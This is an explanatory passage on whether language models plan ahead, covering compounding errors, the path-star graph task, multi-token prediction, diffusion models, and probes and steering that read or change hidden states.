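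Checking each step can keep errors from accumulating. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will write a flawless proof in about 0.5% of attempts. If a checker tests only finished proofs, the model will need about 194 attempts on average, or 9,700 steps. If the checker tests each step and the model retries the ones that fail, it will need about 56 steps on average. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can do this checking, though a valid step may not help complete the proof.

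By 2026, AI systems were producing correct work at lengths where LeCun's formula, with e = 0.001, gives almost no chance of success. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. At ten tokens a line, the formula gives a probability of success with more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. A program that long probably still contains bugs, but it can work despite them, and compilers and tests help find the serious ones.

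Errors matter more in proofs, since one false step can invalidate the whole argument. In 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to October 18 and its Lean version to the next day. Judging by those dates, the models found the proof without Lean's guidance, and Lean confirmed it afterward. The models may still have discarded many failed attempts, which LeCun would probably count as search.

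Not every task has a reliable checker. LeCun says that a system can run or check programs and mathematical proofs, but that other answers more often need a human judge. Language models are so far poor substitutes for that judge. The best of six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. A small model they trained for the purpose did better. When it chose among several attempts by an agent, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs.

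### Errors and planning

LeCun's formula has no term for looking ahead. Hanna and Ameisen's model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan and could have an error rate near zero, while a model with a detailed plan could still get one token in a thousand wrong. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues gave the models the whole plan, but the models failed to carry it out.

However, planning can lower e. A model that writes "an" because it plans to write "accountant" avoids a mistake that a model that doesn't plan ahead might make.

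The formula does show that almost all sufficiently long texts will go wrong if the chance of an irreparable error at each token never falls below some fixed level above zero. The same would be true of a human author, with or without an outline. LeCun's 2024 slides also give a reason to doubt that language models plan that doesn't depend on the error rate: the models perform a fixed number of computational steps for each token.

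## A path-finding task that next-token training fails

LeCun's formula describes what happens when a model with good next-token predictions makes an occasional mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, asked whether training always produces good predictions. They designed a puzzle that a few lines of code can solve, trained language models on it, and found that the models got the first step right no more often than random guessing would. Other researchers have since found several ways to train models to solve it, which helps narrow down why the original models failed.

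### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a center with several arms of equal length. This one has three arms, and each node has a number as its name:

- 17 → 4 → 62 → 35
- 17 → 81 → 9 → 50
- 17 → 28 → 73 → 12

The model doesn't see the arms laid out like this. Its prompt lists the connections in random order and then names the center and the end of one arm:

9→50, 17→28, 4→62, 17→81, 73→12, 62→35, 17→4, 81→9, 28→73; start 17, goal 50

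The correct answer is 17, 81, 9, 50. Every example uses new numbers and a new order, so the model has to learn a general method.

Once the model has written 81, the rest is easy, because only one connection leads onward from 81 and only one from 9. Choosing 81 is harder, because three connections leave the center and they all look alike until followed to the end. The simplest method is to start from the goal. Only 9 leads to 50, only 81 leads to 9, and 81 is next to the center. A model that does this in its hidden states before writing 81 is planning backward, although it is given the goal, unlike a poet looking for a rhyme.

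### Why the first step stays a guess

Teacher forcing gives the model a shortcut. When the model predicts 9, the correct 81 is already in its input, so it only has to look up the connection that starts at 81. It can predict 50 from 9 the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

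The shortcut doesn't help with the first step. There, the best a model that ignores the goal can do is give every neighbor of the center the same probability. With five arms, its loss is log 5, or about 1.61. A model that solved the puzzle would have a loss of zero, so the training objective does favor the right solution.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training rarely finds this solution because a partly correct version doesn't lower the loss. Suppose a network could perform any of ten operations at each step, and only one of them finds the node before the current one. To trace a path back four steps, it needs the one correct combination out of 10,000. A single wrong operation leads to an arbitrary node, so the final guess is no better than before. The search would be much easier for a network that tended to repeat the same operation, since it would have only ten possibilities to try.

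The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 examples for each graph size: a small transformer, OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which does not use attention. On graphs with five arms and paths of five nodes, all three fit the training examples but found the right path in only 19.1% to 20.2% of new ones. When the researchers started them on a randomly chosen arm, the networks followed it to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

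The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large, in percent. Path length is the number of nodes on the path, including the center and the goal.

| Arms | Path length | Ordinary training | First node only | Path written backward | Hidden path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
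| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

For the "first node only" column, the model had to predict only the node next to the center. That removed the shortcut, but the model still did no better than guessing, so the first step seems to be just as hard without the shortcut. The shortcut does harm because it lets the model learn the later nodes by following connections, so training on those nodes no longer teaches it to work back from the goal.

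Writing the path backward, from the goal to the center, turns every step into a simple lookup, and GPT-2 Large then solved every graph. In the last column, the researchers replaced the true path in the model's input with a meaningless token, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large often learned to do this, getting the nodes nearest the goal right first. The networks trained from scratch almost always failed. Frydenlund also notes in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that the method did not work consistently, but considers the results further evidence against teacher forcing.

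Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects fiction. A novelist may decide on a twist first and then plant the clues. A model trained on the finished novel from left to right can learn to predict the twist from the clues before it without learning to plant clues. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

### Learning the graph as well as the path

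In those experiments, the loss covered only the path. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, also trained the network to predict each token of the graph description, as ordinary pretraining would. Their autoregressive transformers, with about 21 million weights, exceeded 95% accuracy on most of the graph sizes tested. The same networks, trained on the same number of examples, failed when the loss covered only the path.

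They don't fully understand why this helps. One plausible reason is that the description itself has regularities. For example, a node that has already started one connection can't start another unless it is the center. Learning to predict the description may train the network to represent how the connections fit together, and it could then use that information to trace the path.

The method still needed a lot of data. Trainin and colleagues allowed up to 50 million examples without repeating any, and some graphs remained unsolved. Accuracy rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. The researchers think the network learned single connections at the first jump and learned to chain them at the second. The hidden states of the trained networks encoded each node's distance from the center.

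Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, took the graph out of the prompt. They trained a transformer to memorize the individual connections of one huge path-star graph, and also trained it on complete paths to some of the arm ends. Then they named an end whose full path was not in the training data and asked for the path from the center. The model succeeded even on very large graphs, although it still wrote from left to right and had to choose the difficult first node before the others.

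Their explanation is that the network had learned something like a map. The vectors for the nodes reflected how close the nodes were in the whole graph, even for nodes that had never appeared together in training. To choose the first move, the network could then pick whichever of the center's neighbors was closest to the goal, which takes a single step of computation. If it had stored the connections as a lookup table, each node's vector would be arbitrary, and finding the first move would require the same long chain of lookups as before. Memorizing connections doesn't require such a map, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't yet say why it forms in a transformer.

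This suggests that a model may plan more easily with facts it learned in training than with facts from the prompt. But the evidence comes from artificial graphs, and these researchers describe earlier results on similar reasoning in natural language as mixed.

### Training on several tokens ahead

Another remedy is **multi-token prediction**, in which extra output heads predict tokens further ahead from the same position. With k heads, the loss is

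L = −Σₜ Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), for m from 1 to k

where pₘ is the distribution from the head that looks m tokens ahead.

In the example, a model with three heads has to predict 81, 9 and 50 when it has only reached 17. The head for 50 can copy the goal from the prompt. The head for 9 has to find the node before the goal, which takes one lookup, and the head for 81 has to do one more lookup. Training with three heads therefore rewards each stage of working backward, while next-token training rewards only the finished result. After training, developers can remove the extra heads and generate text one token at a time as usual, or keep them for speculative decoding.

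There are several versions of this method. In the design that Gloeckle and colleagues published in 2024, the heads work side by side. The Chinese company DeepSeek arranged them in a chain for its V3 model, so that each later head also receives the true token just before the one it has to predict. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, propose an easier target called token-order prediction. A single extra output layer ranks tokens by how soon they will appear, without having to say exactly where. They trained small transformers on 300,000 examples for each graph size and got these accuracies, in percent:

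| Training method | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 parallel heads | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 parallel heads | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| 2 chained heads | 100 | 32.5 | 100 | 19.2 |
| 4 chained heads | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A score of 0.1% is far below the 20% expected from guessing an arm and following it, so those models had not even learned the shortcut. Four parallel heads solved every graph except the largest. The chained heads did no better than guessing on the longer paths, perhaps because the true tokens they receive make the shortcut available again.

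Teoh and colleagues tried a different kind of extra prediction, training a transformer so that a small additional network could predict its next hidden state from the current one and the next token. The transformer scored close to 100% on all three graphs they tested, the largest with seven arms and paths of seven nodes, after training on only 200,000 examples. Multi-token prediction did not solve all three, even with enough heads to reach the goal from the center.

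The benefits for ordinary language are less clear. Zuhri and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights and compared them on nine standard benchmarks. Compared with the next-token model, the model with four parallel heads scored lower on seven benchmarks, while the token-order model scored higher on seven. Predicting an exact word several tokens ahead is often impossible in ordinary text, and Zuhri and colleagues think this makes multi-token prediction too hard to be a good training aid.

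### How extra predictions teach a model to work backward

Multi-token prediction has benefits beyond making the shortcut less useful. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on binary trees, where the path branches at every node, so the model can never just follow the only connection available. On this task, next-token training did improve with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most cases.

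The gains on other puzzles varied. In 3-SAT, the solver must assign true or false to a set of variables so that every condition in a list holds. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. In Countdown, where the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues analyzed a simplified two-layer transformer on a graph with two arms and a single node between the center and each end. Finding the path takes two operations. The first layer can fetch the goal from the prompt, and the second can find the node that leads to it.

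Next-token training has trouble starting to learn this. Fetching the goal in the first layer lowers the loss only if the second layer already uses it, and the second layer can't learn to use the goal until the first layer provides it. An extra head that predicts two tokens ahead solves this problem. The token two places ahead is the goal itself, so fetching it in the first layer lowers the loss whatever the second layer does. The second layer then has only a single lookup to learn.

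Huang and colleagues proved that training goes through these two stages in their simplified model, where the extra head reads the first layer's output directly. The proof doesn't apply as it stands to real systems, where the extra heads sit near the top of the network. But they saw a similar backward pattern of attention in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms.

### The depth ceiling

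In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how long a path models can learn to trace without writing anything down. They trained each model on paths of a single length and asked it only for the node next to the center. Depth is the number of nodes on an arm, not counting the center. The example above has a depth of 3, and the shortest paths in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments had a depth of 4.

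| Model | Training | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million weights | 100,000 examples, from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 examples | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 examples | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 examples | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 examples | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | a few examples in the prompt | 7 |

OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues put solved examples in its prompt and switched off its written reasoning. Without the examples, the model reached a depth of 5.

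To count as reaching a depth, a model only had to do clearly better than guessing for at least one number of arms. At a depth of 6 with ten arms, for example, GPT-5.4 chose the right node about 42% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Part of the reason Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed completely may be that even their shortest paths were one step longer than a small transformer could learn here. But the limit also depends on how the model is trained. Zuhri and colleagues' next-token models failed on shorter paths that they should have been able to learn. Those models were trained on whole paths, which makes the shortcut available, while Xu and colleagues trained theirs on the first node alone.

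Fine-tuned models usually went from nearly perfect accuracy to guessing when the depth increased by one. At the greatest depth they could learn, though, success was inconsistent across different numbers of arms. Qwen 3-32B learned a depth of 5 with four or five arms but not with two, three or ten. GPT-4o learned it with every number of arms tested except four. Training seems to find the solution by chance, and sometimes doesn't find it. If the networks couldn't carry out five steps, they should have failed in all these cases.

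Some models could also trace longer paths than they could learn directly. After training at a depth of 5, the best ones did better than guessing at depths of up to 8, although training at a depth of 6 or more never got them past guessing. In 95% of its errors beyond its training depth, Qwen 2.5-7B found the correct arm but stopped at the wrong node on it. It seemed to be working back from the goal and running out of steps.

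Easier examples can help a network find the method. Xu and colleagues cite experiments by Saparov and colleagues in which training on a mix of short and long paths enabled small transformers to learn to trace at least 15 steps in a single forward pass. When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out the backward path before answering, it learned to handle 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

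It is hard to tell from the table what more training could achieve, because the larger models had far fewer examples and GPT-4o had only 100. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data alone would remove the limit, because the failures were abrupt and more data had not fixed them in the open models. However, Trainin and colleagues' autoregressive transformers learned five-arm graphs with a depth of 4, one step deeper than Xu and colleagues' small transformer managed. Trainin and colleagues' models had millions of examples and also learned to predict the graph description.

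Xu and colleagues find this limit reassuring for safety. If models can't discover long plans in their hidden states, they may have to write complex reasoning down, where people can check it.

### Text diffusion models

A **text diffusion model** can generate tokens out of order. In the most common version, masked diffusion, the training program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate an answer, the program starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over many rounds, typically starting with the network's most confident predictions.

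On the path-star task, Trainin and colleagues found that a diffusion model fills in the path from back to front. It starts next to the goal and leaves the difficult first step until last, when that step has become a simple lookup like the others. When they built graphs that branched near both ends and named a node in the middle of the path, the model started at that node and worked outward. The diffusion models needed far fewer examples than autoregressive ones, and the gap grew with the size of the graph.

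To check that the order of writing explained the difference, Trainin and colleagues changed the task. When both kinds of model had to write the path backward, they needed about the same number of examples. They also did about equally well when asked only for the first node, because the diffusion model then had no later positions to fill in first. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models had found an order of writing that made looking ahead unnecessary, and had not learned to do it.

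This advantage shrinks when the model works faster by filling in more nodes per round. On paths of 20 nodes with two arms, the model averaged over 99% accuracy per node when it filled in one or two nodes per round, but 76% with four and 36% with eight. Practical systems also tend to write long texts in blocks, finishing each block before starting the next. When Trainin and colleagues split a path into two blocks, the model filled in the first from left to right, because it could not yet use the end of the path.

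Diffusion models can also be difficult to train. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, found that standard versions gave erratic results during training on path-finding. These models also could not reliably learn linear regression, which requires inferring a numerical rule from examples in the prompt, but they did better than autoregressive models on Sudoku.

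Wang and colleagues think the difference depends on how strongly a task favors a particular order. A Sudoku grid has no natural starting point. Words in a sentence depend heavily on the words just before them, and predicting randomly hidden tokens makes little use of this dependence. They built two hybrids that write from left to right within each block but can work on the blocks in a more flexible order. One was as stable as an autoregressive model on linear regression and still did well on Sudoku. The other kept diffusion's advantage on path-finding.

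As of 2026, neither autoregressive nor diffusion models are better at everything. Trainin and colleagues compared released models on three planning tasks without further training. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind derived from its autoregressive Gemma 4, did best on Countdown and Sudoku. It did much worse than the others at planning trips between cities, largely because the scoring program could not read its answers. The models also differed in size, training and access to written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion. Wang and colleagues report that diffusion models often still lag behind autoregressive models on ordinary language tasks, including mathematical reasoning.

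### Order, training signal or network?

The main obstacle is that next-token training rewards the correct first step but gives almost no reward for learning part of the method, so a network can keep guessing throughout training. Training it to also predict later tokens or the graph itself rewards that partial learning, and transformers then solve graphs on which they previously failed. This supports Blondel and colleagues, who attributed the failure to the difficulty of finding the solution rather than to the objective itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan's criticism of teacher forcing still holds in practice, however.

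Writing from left to right makes the task harder but not impossible. A left-to-right model has to trace the whole path before it writes the first node, while a diffusion model can write down one step at a time. But the models trained with extra predictions learned the task while still writing from left to right.

The network's fixed number of layers matters mainly for long paths, some of which will be too long to trace in one pass. Ordinary training fails at four or five steps, well short of that limit. Transformers can trace paths of that length, since other training methods teach them to.

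Planning a rhyme or choosing "an" before "accountant" probably requires much less planning than finding a path through a path-star graph. The model has to trace only a step or two back from the later word, and ordinary text provides many partial clues. Failure on path-star graphs is therefore weak evidence that a language model can't plan a line of verse.

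## Reading future text from a model's hidden states

Artificial puzzles show what a network can learn, but not what an ordinary language model's hidden states contain as it writes. Researchers have searched those states for information about upcoming text, mostly with probes, and can often predict later words, the length of an answer, the topic of the next paragraph or the kind of event that comes next in a story. A probe alone can't show whether the model uses this information to plan.

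### How a probe works

Suppose a model has to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. To find out whether its hidden states reveal the animal in advance, a researcher could train a **linear probe** for "dog":

1. Run the model on many story openings, save the hidden state h at the last token of each, and let the model write on.
2. Label each saved state 1 if the animal turned out to be a dog and 0 otherwise.
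3. On about 60% of the examples, adjust a list of weights w and a number b until the formula below comes as close as possible to the labels. The language model itself doesn't change.
4. Use another 20% to choose the layer that works best.
5. Test the probe on the remaining 20%.

p(dog) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The product w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and the rest of the formula turns it into a probability. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the information must be fairly easy to read. A probe with an extra layer can extract more information, but it is also more likely to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state.

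A probe's score means little without a baseline. One baseline is a probe that always gives the most common answer. If 40% of the animals are dogs, a probe that always answers "not a dog" is right 60% of the time. A second is the same probe trained on a network with random weights, which shows how much the probe can learn without the model's training. A third is a predictor that sees only the text. The network computes its hidden states from that text, so such a predictor could in principle work out anything they contain about the future. If a probe beats a good text-only predictor, the model has probably already worked out some of that information.

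Probes can also rely on shortcuts. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) predicted the length of a model's written reasoning quite well on two tasks, but in both, longer questions need longer reasoning, so the probe could have relied on the length of the question. On a task without this shortcut, the hidden states revealed much less. *Before the Choice* found another shortcut. A probe for the path that a model did not choose could identify the chosen path and get the answer by elimination.

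### Later words and necessary steps

A model should continue "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the hidden state at "in" already contains information about "York". They studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and tried several ways of reading the token after the next one. A table of which token usually follows another was right 20.1% of the time, and linear probes did somewhat better. The best method was right over 48% of the time. It inserted the hidden state into a second run of GPT-J, using a prompt the researchers had trained to bring out the later token.

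This method worked best on hidden states from the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to read at the last layer. Accuracy was 26% when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 0.3, and 95% when the probability was above 0.9. Names such as "New York City" were no easier to read than other text.

The 48% probably overstates how much the single hidden state contains. The second run also received the true next token, so GPT-J could use what it had learned about words that follow "New". The researchers also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which leaves out much of the less predictable text.

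Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for something closer to a plan. They trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on artificial school math problems. In a simple example, X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the task is to find Y. The shortest solution computes X and then Y, without computing E. The training data contained only shortest solutions, and the trained network rarely wrote an unnecessary step. It therefore had to distinguish the quantities it needed from those it didn't without writing out that reasoning.

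A probe could make this distinction before the solution began. The researchers added the description of one quantity to the end of the question, and the probe predicted whether the solution would need it. It was right for 99.8% of quantities in problems with 15 operations, the longest in one set of training data, and for 94.7% in problems with 23. This was far better than always giving the more common answer or using the same probe on a network with random weights.

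The network's mistakes are stronger evidence. When the researchers asked a different question about the same problem, the network sometimes computed quantities it didn't need. The probe had already marked between 51% and 84% of these as necessary, depending on the type of problem, although it was wrong about at most a tenth of all quantities. A probe that solved the problems by itself would not be expected to make the same mistakes as the network. However, the network was small and was trained only on these problems.

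### Properties of a whole answer

Later experiments turned to ordinary chat models. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, saved the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small nonlinear probes to predict six properties of the answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a math solution
- the animal in a story
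- the option chosen in a multiple-choice question after a short explanation
- whether the chosen option would be correct
- whether the model would judge a statement correctly

For the story task, the prompt gave the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. The researchers left out answers that named the animal in the first two words and kept only those naming one of the four most common animals. They used greedy decoding, so each prompt had a single answer to predict.

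In models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the probes predicted all six properties better than random guessing, and they still did so on prompts from a different collection. Within each family of models, the probes predicted length and animals better in larger models. When asked how long their own answers would be, base models gave estimates that were almost unrelated to the true length, and chat models did only slightly better.

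As the model wrote, the probes' accuracy in predicting the animal and the correctness of an answer started high, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model first forms a rough overview, then concentrates on local wording. They leave open whether the information the probes detect affects what the model writes.

### Predictable without a plan

Dong and colleagues treat a successful prediction as planning by definition. Hanna and Ameisen raise the main objection, using the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After the model writes 6, its hidden state has to encode that number so that it can write 8. A probe can read the 6, add 20 and correctly predict that the model will write 26 ten steps later. This works for any distance, but the probe does the looking ahead, since the model only ever adds two.

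Properties of an answer, such as its length, can be predictable for similar reasons. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a question about the capital of France. A model has to recognize the type of question to write the first word of its answer, and a probe can predict the likely length from that. Random guessing is therefore a weak baseline for this task, and a predictor given the question would be a better one.

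Even when a hidden state encodes a later word, the model may not use that information. Later layers multiply the hidden state by their own weights, and information affects the output only if those weights respond to it. A probe learns separate weights, so it can read information that no later layer uses. *Before the Choice* cites work in which probes accurately read properties that a model did not need for its task.

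The math network of Ye and colleagues also encoded more than its answers required. Before the network had seen the question, a probe could tell with about 99% accuracy which quantities depended on which, even for quantities that the solution never mentioned. This may have been useful preparation, since the question could have been about any of them. But it means that a quantity the probe can read will not necessarily appear in the solution.

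To test whether models use this information, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. In Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, their probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then paired prompts that led to different animals. At the last token of the first prompt, they replaced the hidden states in every layer with those from the second. If these states determined the animal, the first story should have switched to the second story's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

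The model could still read the rest of the first prompt through attention, so information stored at earlier positions may have determined the animal. But the hidden states that the probe had read did not determine it. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the sentences did little to prepare for a particular animal, since a "small, curious fox" could just as well have been a cat.

### The next paragraph

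A probe with fixed categories can detect only what the researcher chose in advance. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, instead tried to turn hidden states into text. They took the states at the break between two paragraphs in texts generated by Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and used two methods to reconstruct the second paragraph.

The first method inserts the states into a new run of the same model, whose input is only a start marker and a paragraph break, and lets it write. The second uses a linear map to turn the states into a vector that a separate program can decode into text. For comparison, the researchers let the model write after seeing the first few tokens of the real paragraph. They measured how similar each result was to the original:

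| What the reconstruction had to work with | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Hidden states, inserted into a new run | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Hidden states, decoded with a linear map | 0.55 |
| The whole text so far | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break were therefore about as useful for predicting the coming paragraph as five of its tokens. They revealed the topic better than the details. In ratings by a language model, 76% of the texts from the linear map were at least in a related field, compared with 51% of those written after ten real tokens. But only 3% of them shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 15% of the texts from inserted states and 17% of those written after five real tokens.

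A model can represent the next paragraph's topic without having a plan for the paragraph. The topic helps predict the paragraph's first word, so the model needs it at the break anyway, and it would count as what Wu and colleagues call a breadcrumb. The timing fits this explanation. In a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, Pochinkov and colleagues tracked pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. Texts reconstructed from tokens just before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, which rose to 0.48 at the break. They conclude that the model is relatively shortsighted and concentrates on the current paragraph.

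They also tried to read an outline of the whole answer from the hidden states just after the prompt. About 54% of the decoded outlines matched the subject of the real outline at least moderately, but only 24% shared even minimal details with it.

### How far ahead, and along how many paths

A probe's score depends partly on how capable the probe is and how complicated its target is. To avoid this, *Internal Planning in Language Models* sorted hidden states into a limited number of groups. It then counted how often each group for the text so far occurred together with each group for a later step. From these counts it calculated the mutual information between the two:

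I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here a and b run over the groups for the earlier and later states. The result is zero if the two are independent, and it increases the more you can infer about one from the other. Only comparisons within an experiment are meaningful, because sorting the states into groups discards detail.

The models were small and trained from scratch for each task. On text from an artificial grammar, the hidden states contained only about a fifth as much information about a token ten places further on as about the next token. On path-finding puzzles with two nodes between start and goal, the hidden states for the puzzle contained more information about the second node than about the first, although the model had to write the first one sooner. This would make sense if the model worked backward from the goal.

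Each puzzle also had two correct paths and a decoy path that did not solve it. The paths shared no nodes that could give the answer away. For puzzles that a model solved, the researchers compared how much its hidden states revealed about the correct path it did not write with how much they revealed about the decoy. The last column shows the first amount divided by the second.

| Nodes on the path | Training | Puzzles solved | Unused correct path relative to decoy |
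|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Next token | 92% | 7.60 |
| 4 | Several tokens ahead | 88% | 6.29 |
| 6 | Next token | 60% | 1.45 |
| 6 | Several tokens ahead | 85% | 1.82 |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models kept some information about a solution they never wrote down. This doesn't establish planning for skeptics who define it as searching through alternatives, because a network could encode both correct paths by tracing all connections back from the goal, without comparing the two.

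### Events in two thousand stories

Stories come closer to what people usually mean by planning, since an author may know what will happen long before choosing the words. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, gave four open models with 24 to 32 billion weights the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. GPT-6 Sol then marked the main events in all 2,000 stories, 23,355 in total or about 12 per story. It labeled each event by what changed:

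- **Internal:** a character's thoughts, feelings or motives (54.5% of events)
- **Social:** relationships or social structure (25.8%)
- **World:** the outside world, such as a place or who owns something (58.1%)

An event could have more than one label. Three people checked the marked events in 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 91.9% of those events as main events. They accepted only 4.9% of clear background passages and 28.6% of minor actions. Their labels mostly agreed with GPT-6 Sol's, though agreement was lowest for internal changes.

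The researchers saved the hidden states at the end of each event and trained linear probes on them to predict the labels of the next event and later ones. For each model, they used 300 stories for training, 100 for choosing the layer and 100 for testing. They kept all events from a story in the same set, so no probe was tested on a story used to train it.

The score was average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks the events that have a label above those that don't. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a constant guess scores the share of events with that label. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on vectors from Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns text into lists of numbers. This text-only predictor received the story up to the same character. The table shows the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels.

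| Model | Constant guess | Text, whole story so far | Text, average over sections | Text, last three sentences | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.472 | 0.572 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.430 | 0.575 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.653 | 0.754 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.590 | 0.656 |

Hidden states predicted the next event better than any of the text vectors in all four models. They also predicted better than a constant guess for at least four events ahead in every model, and for nine in Gemma. This advantage shrank with distance. In OLMo, it fell from 0.229 for the next event to 0.094 for the fourth.

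Beyond the next event, however, the probes no longer reliably beat the two main text-only predictors, which used either the whole story so far or the average over its sections. By the fourth event, the better of these two predictors scored slightly higher than the probes in three of the four models. Most of the apparent foresight could therefore come from the text already written. For example, a story about a family quarrel will probably contain more changes in relationships, even if the writer hasn't planned them.

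The advantage for the next event is harder to explain away, but consecutive events were only 344 characters apart on average, or roughly 60 words. Some of the information in the hidden states may just help the model write the next sentence. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger text-only predictor might eliminate the advantage.

They then tested whether the information could change a story. They took the probe that predicts whether a social event comes next, turned its weights into a direction, and added that direction to the hidden states of one layer at the end of the prompt and at every later token. Subtracting it should have made social events rarer. The table shows how the average share of social events per story changed, in percentage points, compared with no steering. A strength of 1 is the normal variation of the hidden states along this direction.

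| Strength | OLMo, added | OLMo, subtracted | Gemma, added | Gemma, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −11.7 | −13.9 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −23.7 | −23.7 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −26.5 | −26.5 |

In OLMo, with 100 stories per setting, steering both raised and lowered the share of social events as intended at the two highest strengths. A random direction of the same size lowered that share by 7 to 8 points, so the increases did not come from disturbing the model in general. But at strength 16, adding the social-event direction also lowered the shares of internal and world events by 7.0 and 9.8 points. At strength 32, seven of the 100 stories contained no events.

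Steering never worked as intended in Gemma, which was tested on 30 stories per setting. Weak steering had no clear effect. At strength 8, most of the stories broke down, and at 16 and above all of them did, so the drops in the table come from ruined text. Yet Gemma's probe for whether a social event comes next scored almost as well as OLMo's (0.673 and 0.679). A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how well steering along its direction will work. The researchers can't say whether the difference comes from the models or from details such as the choice of layer.

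The success in OLMo is not evidence of a plan either, because a constant push toward relationships at every token could fill a story with them one sentence at a time, without the model ever deciding on an event in advance. To show that the model normally uses the information at the end of one event to write the next, the researchers would have to change the hidden state only at the end of the first event.

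### What a failed probe shows

A probe can fail even if the information is there. It may have been trained on the wrong layer or position, or on too few examples. The information may also have a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are each either 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the next event is social whenever the two are equal. A later layer could easily compare them. But a linear probe can only add them up with fixed weights, so training would leave it predicting a probability of 0.5 in every case.

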